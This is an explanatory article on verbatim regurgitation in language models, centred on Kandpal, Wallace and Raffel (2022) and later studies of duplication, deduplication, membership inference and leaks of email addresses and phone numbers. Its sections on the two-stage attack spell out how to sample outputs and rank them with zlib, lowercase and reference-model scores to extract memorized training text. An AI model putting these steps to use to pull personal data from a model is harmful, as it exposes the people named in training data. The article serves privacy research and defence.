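# Duplicated training text and verbatim regurgitation in language models: the finding of Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) and later tests

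## Training-data extraction and duplicated web text

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Sometimes its output matches a passage of that text word for word, which researchers call regurgitation. In training-data extraction, someone without access to the training data queries the model and tries to identify copied passages in its output. These passages can include personal details or copyrighted work, so extraction matters to debates over privacy and copyright.

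Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, attributed much of the regurgitation to repeated text in the training data. They reported that regurgitation grows superlinearly with a passage's duplicate count, the number of times it occurs in the training data, so doubling the count more than doubles the rate. They also found that deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, sharply reduces regurgitation. Their paper analyzes an attack that Wallace and Raffel had helped develop two years earlier.

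### Probability, perplexity and sampling

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fifty tokens came to about 127 characters, or 25 words, in the training set that Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, examined. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these next-token probabilities:

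Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A product of many fractions shrinks fast, so a long passage looks improbable beside a short one however ordinary it is. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The phrase has probability 1/64, and its perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. The model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens, and more predictable text would have a lower perplexity.

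Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it computes with, to make the training text more probable. Taken to its limit, this would produce a model that had memorized all of that text, but large models seemed far from that limit. OpenAI's GPT-2 trained for about 12 epochs, or full passes, on 40 gigabytes of web text, and its prediction error on that text was only about 10 percent lower than on text it had never seen. This gap is an average, so it can hide a few passages that the model predicts abnormally well. Many people were therefore mistaken to infer from small gaps like this that such models hardly copy.

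A language model generates text one token at a time, appending each token before picking the next. Plain random sampling draws each token according to its probability. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Temperature sampling shifts probability towards the likely tokens when the temperature is below 1 and flattens the distribution when it is above 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, top-2 sampling gives the first two 0.67 and 0.33, while a temperature of 0.5 gives the three roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same output.

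### The two-stage attack

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) introduced the attack in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They had the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 generate a lot of text, then ranked the outputs by how likely each was to be a copy of training text. This ranking is a form of membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data.

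For the first stage they generated three sets of 200,000 samples, each sample 256 tokens long. The first set used top-k sampling (k = 40) from an empty prompt. For the second, they lowered the temperature from 10 to 1 over the first 20 tokens, so that the openings varied widely but the model could still continue a memorized passage once it had begun one. For the third, they prompted GPT-2 with five to ten tokens of text from the web.

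The obvious ranking puts the samples with the lowest perplexity first. It works badly. Text can be predictable without being a copy, and GPT-2 gave very high probability to strings such as "I love you" repeated over and over, or the numbers from 1 to 100. What the attacker wants is text that this particular model finds easy and that ought to be hard. Kandpal and colleagues write the resulting scores as a ratio:

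score = easiness of the text ÷ perplexity of the text under the attacked model

"Easiness" is a slightly awkward name, since a larger value means a harder text. It comes in three versions:

- **Reference model:** the perplexity of the text under a second model. That model may have trained on other data, or it may be too small to have memorized as much. Kandpal and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2.
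- **zlib:** the length of the text after compression with zlib, a standard compression program. Repetitive strings compress to almost nothing and so get low scores.
- **Lowercase:** the attacked model's own perplexity on the text with every capital letter made small. A model that has memorized a headline, capitals included, may do much worse on the altered version.

To take invented numbers, a memorized address might have a perplexity of 2 under the attacked model and 30 under the reference model, for a score of 15. An endless "I love you" might have perplexities of 1.5 and 1.6, for a score barely above 1. (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues wrote their ratios the other way up, with the attacked model's perplexity on top, and used logarithms in some of them. They also tried a second reference model, plain perplexity and a sliding window, which made six rankings in all.)

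They then took 100 high-ranking samples from each combination of three sets of samples and six ranking methods, 1,800 in total. They searched the web for each one by hand, and GPT-2's creators checked the candidates against the training data. They found 604 distinct memorized passages. Among top-k samples, 9 of the 100 they chose by perplexity alone were copies, compared with 59 of the 100 they chose with zlib. The best combination, web prompts ranked with zlib, reached 67 of 100. They inspected only 0.3% of the 600,000 samples, so 604 is a lower bound.

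### Judging a detector

A membership score is useful only if it separates copied training text from other text. One of two common measures of this is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct flags against false ones. It equals the share of pairs in which a training passage scores higher than a passage from outside the training data. For example, if four training passages score 12, 9, 5 and 2, and four others score 8, 4, 3 and 1, there are 16 possible pairs. The training passage scores higher in 12 of them, so the AUC is 12/16, or 0.75. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.0.

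The other measure is the true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is fixed in advance. If the attacker will tolerate no false alarms, the cutoff must be above 8, and only the passages scoring 12 and 9 are caught, for a true-positive rate of 50 percent. Allowing one false alarm in four lowers the cutoff to just above 4 and raises the true-positive rate to 75 percent.

These two measures can give very different results. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1 percent of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, while Attack B is right 50.05 percent of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but A is dangerous to the people it identifies and B is useless. The paper therefore recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive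 rate.

The advice matters especially for generated text, because copies are rare. Kandpal and colleagues found that about one in 1,000 of the 100-character spans their models generated was a copy, and they set the false-positive rate at 0.1 percent to match. Even that rate is not especially strict. In a million spans with 1,000 copies, a detector that caught half of the copies would flag those 500 along with about 1,000 spans that were not copies.

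### Unprompted copying and extractable text

Kandpal and colleagues study what a model writes without a prompt. Much of the other evidence on duplication comes from tests in which the researcher has the training data, gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it supplies the rest. Carlini, Lee and colleagues call a string "extractable with k tokens of context" if greedy decoding produces it exactly after the k tokens that precede it in the training data. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context.

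A model that rarely copies training text unprompted can still contain a great deal of extractable text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used web prompts to find 273 memorized passages, but GPT-2 did not reliably reproduce any of them when given the same short prompt again. It reproduced nearly all of them with high probability when the prompt included everything that preceded the passage in the sample. The unprompted rate is closer to what an attacker without the training data faces, while the prefix test is closer to a worst case.

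Terms for extraction and memorization vary. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, call the prefix test "discoverable extraction". *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, describes it as the most widely used working definition of memorization. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, calls text "extractable" if it can be drawn out by a prompt built without access to the training data. It uses a stricter label, "k-extractable", for text that the model completes from the k tokens before it.

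The prefix test can miss memorized text and can also count predictable text as memorized. Hayes and colleagues show a passage that greedy decoding missed because one token was only the model's second most likely, although top-k sampling produced the whole passage 16.2 percent of the time. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested for the opposite error by having OLMo 2 32B complete Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced 7.54 percent of ten-token endings from its training data, but also about 1.84 percent of comparable endings it had never seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent copying was due to predictability. They argue that any claim of memorization needs a matched comparison like this. The 100-character spans in the 2022 paper, at something like 40 tokens each, are less likely to match by chance than ten-token endings, though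 a stock phrase or a run of numbers still could.

### Why web text stays repetitive

Most web datasets are deduplicated, but usually at the document level, where only one copy of identical pages is kept. This leaves paragraphs and advertisements that recur inside thousands of different pages. C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages, was deduplicated more finely, by removing repeated paragraphs. These were found by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each paragraph. Changing a single character changes the hash, so a sentence repeated in slightly different paragraphs can remain in the dataset.

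In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word passage about wedding design 61,036 times in C4's training portion. A notice about downloading wallpaper occurred 40,340 times, and a paragraph on sending in goods for repair occurred 5,900 times. About 7 percent of C4's tokens were in a stretch of at least 50 tokens that also occurred elsewhere in the dataset. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, the share was 19 percent. These are exact duplicates. C4 also contains fuzzy duplicates, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the cities and dates.

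Kandpal and colleagues counted only exact duplicates, reasoning that an attacker seeking something like a social security number needs every digit. They used two datasets, OpenWebText (39 gigabytes) and C4 (750 gigabytes by their figure, 350 by Lee and colleagues'). Each contains millions of distinct 400-character sequences that occur at least ten times, and some sequences occur tens of thousands of times. They could therefore study a wide range of duplicate counts without adding any text themselves.

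Finding the repeats is a computing problem in its own right, since nobody can compare every passage in such a dataset with every other. Lee and colleagues used a suffix array, which Kandpal and colleagues adapted. The method lists every suffix of the text (the stretch from some position to the end) and sorts the list alphabetically. For the string "banana" the sorted list runs as follows:

| Starting position | Suffix | Opening letters shared with the row above |
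|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | none |
| 4 | ana | a |
| 2 | anana | ana |
| 1 | banana | none |
| 5 | na | none |
| 3 | nana | na |

The array is the column of positions: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Sorting puts suffixes with the same opening next to each other, so one pass down the list finds every repeat. A search for repeats of at least three letters finds "ana", which starts at positions 2 and 4. The list also gives counts, since the three consecutive rows that begin with "a" show that the letter occurs three times. For a real dataset, Lee and colleagues joined all the documents into one string and looked for shared openings of at least 50 tokens. Building the array for C4 took them under 12 hours on a single 96-core machine. Kandpal and colleagues could find the passages that a model's output shared with its training data by going through two such arrays together.

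### The question and the models

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues stressed that some of the text they recovered in the original attack came from a single training document. But the nine random-looking strings of this kind that they listed each occurred between 10 and 311 times within its one document, and GPT-2 was trained on that document about 12 times. Kandpal and colleagues asked how far duplication explains the attack's success. They measured separately how the duplicate count affects the chance that a model generates a passage and the chance that a membership score identifies the copy. They then ran the attack on a model whose training data had gone through sequence-level deduplication, which removes repeated passages inside different documents.

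They trained no models for this and used five that already existed:

| Parameters | Training data | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 117 million | OpenWebText | Mistral, a Stanford project unrelated to the French company |
| 345 million | OpenWebText | Mistral |
| 1.5 billion | OpenWebText | West and colleagues |
| 1.5 billion | C4 | Lee and colleagues |
| 1.5 billion | C4 after sequence-level deduplication | Lee and colleagues |

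The two Mistral models had nearly identical training, so comparing them isolates the effect of size. Comparing the two C4 models isolates the effect of deduplication. Kandpal and colleagues called the set of models "near-state-of-the-art", which was generous even in 2022, because GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had come out two years earlier.

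## Counting duplicates already present in the training data

To measure how often a model copies training text without a prompt, Kandpal and colleagues counted the occurrences of every 100-character sequence in its training set. They then had the model generate a large amount of text and compared how often each sequence appeared there with its count in the training set.

The raw numbers depend on how much text the model generates, and the two training sets differ greatly in size. Kandpal and colleagues therefore scaled every result to an output as long as the model's own training set. This also let them compare each model with an imaginary one that has "perfect memorization" and in effect draws passages at random from the training data. A sequence that occurs d times in the data should appear d times in the imaginary model's output at that length.

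### A steep curve well below the baseline

On a plot with both axes in powers of ten, perfect memorization is a straight line with a slope of 1. Every real model had a steeper slope. On average, a sequence present 10 times in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as one present only once. If the rate follows a power of the duplicate count,

expected copies ∝ dᵅ

then 10ᵅ = 1,000 and α = 3. Proportional copying would have an exponent of 1, and ten occurrences would bring ten times the copies. With an exponent of 3, doubling the count multiplies the copies by eight. Kandpal and colleagues state only that the slope exceeds 1, and the figure of 3 rests on one pair of counts, so it is a rough size and not a law.

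The curve is steep but lies far below the baseline: the models produced a sequence with d occurrences far fewer than d times, and the shortfall was worst at low counts. To stay below the baseline, the curve must flatten somewhere, because an exponent of 3 would eventually carry it above. Suppose that a sequence with one occurrence appeared 0.0001 times in an output as long as the training set (an invented figure). By the cube rule, a sequence with 10 occurrences would appear 0.1 times, and one with 100 occurrences would appear 100 times, which is already perfect memorization.

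Kandpal and colleagues had expected the rate at which a model generates a passage to be closer to proportional to the passage's count in the training data, since a model that reproduces the frequencies of its training data would generate a passage twice as often if it occurred twice as often. They left explaining the excess to future work.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel checked whether the relationship between duplication and copying depended on sequence length, model size or sampling method. The 345-million-parameter Mistral model copied fewer long sequences, which are harder to reproduce exactly, but the curve kept nearly the same shape. It copied more than the 117-million-parameter Mistral model at every duplicate count. Sampling with a smaller k or a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens, produced more copies, but sequences with few duplicates rarely appeared under any sampling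 method.

The most informative check varied the number of epochs. Doubling the epochs led the smaller Mistral model to generate about three times as many copies, roughly regardless of duplicate count. Doubling a passage's duplicate count also doubles the number of times the model trains on it, but an exponent of 3 implies eight times as many generated copies. Unlike extra epochs, extra duplicates raise the passage's share of the training data. Passages with more duplicates may also be different kinds of text, a problem that affects every result of this design.

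### Detecting the copies

An attacker must also recognize a copy after the model has produced one. Kandpal and colleagues grouped the copied sequences in the larger Mistral model's output by duplicate count, from 1 to 800. They then tested how well the three membership scores separated each group from 25,000 generated sequences that did not occur in the training data.

All three scores had an AUC close to 0.5 for sequences that occurred once in the training data, but the AUC reached 0.90 for sequences that occurred many times. The reference-model score did best at nearly every count. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it detected about 10 percent of the copies that occurred once and up to 60 percent of those that occurred many times.

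The 10 percent figure qualifies the paper's summary that detection of unduplicated text is no better than chance. Guessing would catch only 0.1 percent of the copies at that false-positive rate, so the score caught a hundred times as many, though still a minority. An attacker's list would still be mostly false alarms if only one in 1,000 sequences were a copy. For every 1,000 false alarms, it would include about 100 real copies if all of those occurred once in the training data, and about 600 if all were heavily duplicated.

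### Prompted models and a logarithmic trend

Carlini, Lee and colleagues, working at the same time, ran the prefix test on GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Its training set, the Pile, holds 825 gigabytes of books, web pages, code and other text. Because a random sample would have contained almost no heavily repeated passages, they drew 1,000 sequences from each of many narrow bands of duplicate count, such as 6 to 8 occurrences or 724 to 861. They repeated this for ten sequence lengths between 50 and 500 tokens. The model received all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence and had to reproduce those 50 exactly.

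The share of extractable sequences rose log-linearly with the duplicate count, so multiplying the count by a fixed factor added about the same number of percentage points each time. The models completed some sequences that occurred only a few times, but rarely. Longer prompts also made more sequences extractable. With the largest model, 33 percent of the sequences were extractable with 50 tokens of context and 65 percent with 450.

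A logarithm grows more and more slowly, while a cube grows faster and faster, so these results may seem to conflict with those of Kandpal and colleagues. But they describe different quantities. Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured the share of distinct sequences that pass a yes-or-no test, and no share can exceed 100 percent. Kandpal and colleagues measured how many times a sequence appears, which can keep rising long after it has passed any such test. The probability that a model writes a passage unprompted has two factors:

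Pr(passage) = Pr(opening) × Pr(rest | opening)

The prefix test removes the first factor by supplying the opening, and it reduces the second to a yes or no. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 40-token passage a probability of 0.8. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage because each correct token is the most likely one. Random sampling reproduces it with probability 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. If more duplicates raise the probability per token to 0.9, greedy decoding gives the same result, but random sampling now reproduces the passage about 1 time in 68. The rate of copying has risen about 110-fold, while the share of extractable passages has not changed. A model can therefore show a logarithmic trend in the share of extractable passages and a superlinear trend in the rate of copying.

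The prefix test also undercounts copying of the most repeated text. A prefix that occurs in many places may have several continuations, and Carlini, Lee and colleagues accepted only the continuation in the sequence they had sampled. Among sequences with 100 occurrences, 15.8 percent of the outputs matched that continuation, but 32.6 percent matched text somewhere in the training data. The gap widened with more occurrences, reaching 28.4 percentage points at 2,200.

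### Whether further copies keep mattering

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, argued that memorized text is of several kinds and that duplication matters differently for each. They used a public list of all the sequences that the Pythia models, another family trained on the Pile, complete exactly for 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt. They sorted the list by simple rules:

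- **Recitation:** the sequence has at least six duplicates in the training data. Software licenses, website boilerplate and Bible verses are typical.
- **Reconstruction:** the sequence follows a template that a model can continue without having stored it, such as a repeated phrase or a run of rising numbers.
- **Recollection:** the sequence has few duplicates and follows no such template.

Recitation made up most of the memorized text at every model size, which agrees with the 2022 results. But when Prashanth and colleagues fitted a regression to predict which sequences a model would memorize, the duplicate count improved the prediction only for rare text. Among sequences with six or more duplicates, further copies made hardly any difference.

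That is hard to reconcile with the trend that Carlini, Lee and colleagues traced up to 900 occurrences. The regression may partly explain the discrepancy, because it included the model's perplexity on each sequence as a separate predictor. If duplicates lead to memorization by making a sequence more predictable, the regression will attribute their effect to perplexity, and the count will look unimportant. Prashanth and colleagues also acknowledge that their regressions capture only linear dependence, so they are poorly suited to a logarithmic trend.

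Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) found contrary evidence in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, a study of personal data. They searched the output of seven models for real email addresses and phone numbers from the Enron corpus, a collection of about half a million emails from the failed energy company. The Pile includes a version of this corpus, so they could also count how often each address occurred in the training data. They pooled 63 runs of 5,000 outputs each.

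| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses | Recovered at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

The share of addresses recovered barely changed between 1 and 13 occurrences, then climbed steeply. Addresses with 14 or more occurrences made up a fifth of the total but 83 percent of those recovered. Phone numbers followed the same pattern, with the share recovered rising from 1.4 percent at one occurrence to 26.3 percent at 46 or more.

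These figures support the link between duplication and copying, but they do not reproduce the 2022 curve. The share of recovered addresses rose about fourfold between one occurrence and the band of 6 to 13, while Kandpal and colleagues found a thousandfold difference over roughly the same range. Makhlouf and colleagues counted each address once however often it appeared, so their shares cannot exceed 100 percent, but shares below 1 percent are too far from that limit for it to explain the smaller rise. Guesswork may explain more of it. As they point out, a model can produce a real address without copying it by following a common pattern such as first name, dot, last name. A small, steady number of correct guesses would hide any growth in copying at low counts. The first row is also based on only three addresses.

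### Text memorized after one occurrence

Recollection accounted for a small share of the sequences Pythia memorized, but it grew fastest with model size, from 4.49 percent in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34 percent in the 12-billion-parameter one. This matters for privacy because personal details are often rare in the training data.

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, examined complex text that a model trained on only once. They worked mainly with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia and repeated selected experiments on Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model. They measured memorization by counting the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's continuation into the true one, rather than requiring an exact match. Most of what the models had memorized was repeated text, but some complex sequences that appeared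 only once stayed memorized through tens of thousands of further training steps.

The model could not complete many of these sequences at one stage of training but could at a later stage, although it had not trained on them again in between. Duan and colleagues could often recover such text before the later stage by adding a little random noise to the model's parameters. They made 200 noisy copies of the model and kept the best continuation. Drawing 200 samples from the unaltered model at each of several temperatures did not recover the text. A test of the final model alone can therefore miss text that the model has in some sense retained.

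Counts of exact duplicates miss fuzzy duplicates, which differ slightly in wording, so some text that a model appears to have memorized from a single occurrence may have been repeated many times. The examples that Duan and colleagues print include an automated chat-room notice and a blog's disclaimer about product claims, both of which probably exist in many slightly different versions. Prashanth and colleagues found that recollected prose was often legal or liturgical text, which tends to recur with small changes of wording or numbering.

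Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied how Pythia changes during training to find out why a model memorizes some passages only after many copies and others after one. At a series of saved stages, they calculated whether a training step on other text would make the model better or worse at predicting a memorized sequence. These steps tended to undo what the model had learned of recited sequences but had little effect, on average, on recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues infer that recited text needs repetition to repair this damage, while recollected text is stored where other training does not disturb it.

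The evidence is thin so far. The study covered 32 sequences of each kind and simulated the training steps, because the original ones were not fully available. It also failed to reproduce 10 to 20 percent of the sequences on the public list of memorized sequences, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers, which is another reason for caution about exact-match tests.

### Repeated text is often easier text

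Most research on repetition either relies on duplicates already in the data or tests only a few repetition settings, according to *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). Existing duplicates are plentiful and realistic, but the repeated texts were not chosen at random. People repeat licenses, menus and slogans, and a model could easily predict much of this text even if it had never trained on it.

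Carlini, Lee and colleagues ran into this problem with T5, a family of models that learn to fill in missing tokens. T5 filled the gaps perfectly in at least 6.2 percent of sequences that occurred 138 to 158 times, but in fewer than 5.1 percent of those that occurred 159 to 196 times. The difference was too large to be chance. Most of the sequences in the 138 to 158 range consisted mainly of blank space. Duan and colleagues measured the same tendency more broadly, judging a sequence's simplicity by how far zlib could compress it. The model memorized simpler sequences after fewer repeats.

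Giving the same prompts to a model with different training data partly controls for text that is easy to complete without memorization. GPT-2, which did not train on the Pile, completed about 6 percent of the sequences that Carlini, Lee and colleagues used for GPT-Neo, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. The sequences GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Easy text therefore explains only a small part of GPT-Neo's completions.

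Kandpal and colleagues reported no such comparison for their curve, and the exponent is less robust than the total. The thousandfold difference would shrink to a proportional, tenfold one if wording alone made the sequences with ten occurrences 100 times as likely to be generated as those with one. Over 40 tokens, an average advantage of about 12 percent per token is enough to do this. The 2022 curve is good evidence that models copy repeated web text far more often than rare web text, but it cannot establish how much of the steepness comes from the repetition itself. Measuring that would require randomly assigning different duplicate counts to comparable passages.

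The method also requires access to the training data, so outsiders cannot apply it to production models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. In 2026, researchers found that these two models, among others, reproduce long stretches of copyrighted books, as Lemley and Cooper (2026) recount in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*.

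## Comparing models trained with and without duplicates

The steep curve in the 2022 paper comes from comparing different passages, and the repeated ones may be easier for a model to generate. Training a second model on deduplicated data avoids much of this problem because researchers can then compare the two models. Kandpal and colleagues made this comparison using two models that Lee and colleagues had trained on C4, one of them after removing repeated strings of at least 50 tokens.

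### A twentyfold drop in copying

Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples of 256 tokens from each model and counted the distinct 400-character training sequences in the output. They used 400 characters instead of their usual 100 because deduplication had left repeats shorter than 50 tokens in the data. The ordinary model reproduced 1,427,212 of these sequences, or 0.14 percent of all the 400-character sequences in its training data. The model trained on deduplicated data reproduced 68,090, or 0.007 percent, which is about a twentieth as many. Each sequence counts once however often it appears, so a few advertisements repeated many times cannot explain the difference.

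They then tested how well the three membership scores could pick out the copies that remained. For each model they took 25,000 copied sequences and 25,000 new ones, and calculated the AUC:

| Membership score | Ordinary model | Deduplicated model |
|---|---|---|
| zlib | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Lowercase | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Reference model | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Deduplication weakened two of the scores and left the third, which uses a reference model, almost unchanged. An attacker using that third score would have far fewer copies to find but could recognize them about as well as before.

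Kandpal and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that the few passages a deduplicated model still copies are unusual in a way that makes them easy to classify. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same passages became harder to classify with the other two scores. The second is that the reference-model score detects a different kind of memorization, which depends less on duplicates.

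### Counterfactual memorization

The counterfactual memorization of a document is the difference that training on it makes to a model's predictions of it:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly, given the true text before each one. If models trained on a news report predict 80 percent of its tokens correctly and models trained without it predict 45 percent, the report scores 0.35.

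Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained 400 small models on each of three datasets. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about two million documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. The researchers scored each document by how much better the first group predicted it than the second. Text in capital letters, tables and passages in several languages scored highest, while articles written from a template scored low. For example, two nearly identical reports on stock options scored about 0.04, while an old news item in capitals scored 0.65.

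The low scores do not mean that the models had failed to learn the template. If a document has ten near-duplicates, a model that did not train on it has still trained on at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94 percent. Leaving out one copy then changes very little. Among the roughly 38,000 RealNews documents with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the score was −0.39. Regurgitation rises with duplication, while counterfactual memorization falls. (The models trained for 60 epochs, far more than is usual, so the direction of this result is more informative than the size of the scores.)

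The reference-model score approximates the same comparison with less computation, using one outside model in place of the 300. This is why Kandpal and colleagues think it may still work after deduplication. The idea is plausible but untested, and it fits poorly with their own finding that the score was close to chance on text that occurred once in OpenWebText. Their choice of reference model may explain some of the discrepancy. They used the smallest GPT-2, and OpenWebText is an imitation of GPT-2's training set, so the reference model had probably been trained on many of the same pages. It was a better stand-in for a model without the text when the attacked model had been trained on C4. The C4 test also used sequences four times as long, which makes chance matches less likely.

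### Why other estimates are smaller

Estimates of how much deduplication reduces copying range from a twentyfold reduction to no detectable reduction. Three of the estimates come from the same C4 models, so some of the spread isn't due to differences in training.

Lee and colleagues generated 100,000 unprompted samples from each model and measured the share of output tokens in copied stretches of at least 50 tokens. They also tested a third model, whose training data excluded near-duplicate documents but kept repeated strings.

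| Training data | Copied tokens after 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| C4 without near-duplicate documents | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| C4 without repeated 50-token strings | 0.138% | 0.168% |

They summarize this as a tenfold reduction. For the model without repeated strings, the reduction was 14-fold after one epoch and ninefold after two. Kandpal and colleagues got a larger figure for that model by counting distinct, much longer sequences instead of all copied tokens.

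Deduplication helps even less when the models are given a prompt. Carlini, Lee and colleagues ran the prefix test on the same models with passages from C4. Among sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original C4, the ordinary model completed 3.6 percent and the model trained without repeated strings completed 1.2 percent, a threefold drop. Deduplication did not help with sequences that occurred more than about 100 times. They suspect that the removal was incomplete, since any method that can handle hundreds of gigabytes will miss some variants of a heavily repeated text.

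Deduplication should reduce copying less when the researcher supplies the opening of a passage than when the model generates text unprompted. Suppose deduplication makes a model one-fifth as likely to begin a certain passage, and one-quarter as likely to finish it once begun. Unprompted copying of the passage then falls 20-fold, but a test that supplies the opening measures only the fourfold drop in finishing it.

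Deduplication had an even smaller effect in tests on the Pythia models. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) compared the ordinary models with a second set trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. In a prefix test with 32-token prompts, the second set memorized a slightly smaller share of its training data. Even this difference may overstate the effect of deduplication, because the study tested each set on its own training data, and removing duplicates also removes many of the sequences that a model is most likely to complete.

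Biderman and colleagues suggest that extra training offset the benefit of deduplication. Deduplication cut the Pile from about 300 billion tokens to 207 billion, but both sets of models trained on about 300 billion. The models trained on deduplicated data therefore went through it about one and a half times, so passages that had always been unique got about 50% more training. In the 2022 paper, doubling the epochs roughly tripled the number of copies. If the same relationship held here, 1.5 epochs would produce about 1.9 times as many copies as one, which could hide a modest benefit but not a tenfold one.

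The kind of duplicates removed probably matters as well. Pythia's deduplication removed whole documents that nearly matched another, so a license or email signature repeated across otherwise different documents would remain. The same approach worked well on C4, but C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs.

In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) tested whether two 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models, one ordinary and one trained on deduplicated text, leak personal details. He took 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a telephone number, and gave each model the text just before the address or number. A document counted as leaked if any of 32 samples contained the exact address or number, unless the model also produced it after an unrelated prompt. The ordinary model leaked 12.8 percent of the documents and the deduplicated model 14.0 percent.

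Before the check with unrelated prompts, both models had reproduced the details in 77 documents, only the ordinary model in another 9, and only the deduplicated model in another 13. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.52). As Maricato says, 500 documents are too few to reveal a reduction of a few percentage points. But a threefold reduction is very unlikely, because the deduplicated model would then have reproduced the details in about 29 documents, a third of the ordinary model's 86, rather than in 90.

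Repetition may still contribute to leaked addresses despite his result. Makhlouf and colleagues found that most of the addresses they recovered occurred at least 14 times in the training data, and an address can easily occur that often in documents with little else in common. Removing near-duplicate documents would leave nearly all of those occurrences in place.

By contrast, a comparison between model families suggests that deduplication reduces regurgitation, though this evidence is weaker. Carlini, Lee and colleagues also tested OPT, a family of models from Meta whose deduplicated training data overlapped with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model completed a smaller share of Pile sequences than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million parameters. But OPT's developers had also left out parts of the Pile and added other text, so deduplication may explain only part of the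 difference.

### Membership inference on whole documents

Kandpal and colleagues tried to detect copied training text in what the models generated. Someone auditing a model more often starts with a document and asks whether the model trained on it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this with an attack that needs much more computation than the 2022 scores. They trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of documents, so that about 64 had trained on any given document. For each document, they compared the attacked model's prediction error with the errors of the reference models that had trained on that document and those that had not.

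The attack targeted a 140-million-parameter model trained for one epoch on 7 million C4 documents. Its AUC was 0.683 when the model was trained on ordinary C4 and 0.680 when it was trained on deduplicated C4, which is no real difference.

This was a mild test of deduplication. The procedure cut C4 from 364.6 million documents to 350.5 million, or about 4 percent, and Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues call for a test with stricter removal. The small size of the training set had probably already reduced duplication. Its seven million documents are about one-fiftieth of C4, so a passage that occurs in 50 C4 documents would occur about once in a representative sample of that size.

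There is also less reason to expect deduplication to help here than with copying. If a document has duplicates, some of the reference models that supposedly never saw it will have trained on another copy, which makes them harder to distinguish from the models that were meant to see it. Removing duplicates could even make such a document easier to identify as training data.

Repeating all the data had a much larger effect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for one epoch on a full dataset, then retrained it from scratch for two epochs on half of it, so the total amount of training was the same. The AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model with only about 524,000 training documents, the AUC was 0.604 after one epoch, 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1.0 after 13. In the 44-million-parameter model, however, the second epoch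 brought no clear improvement at very low false-positive rates.

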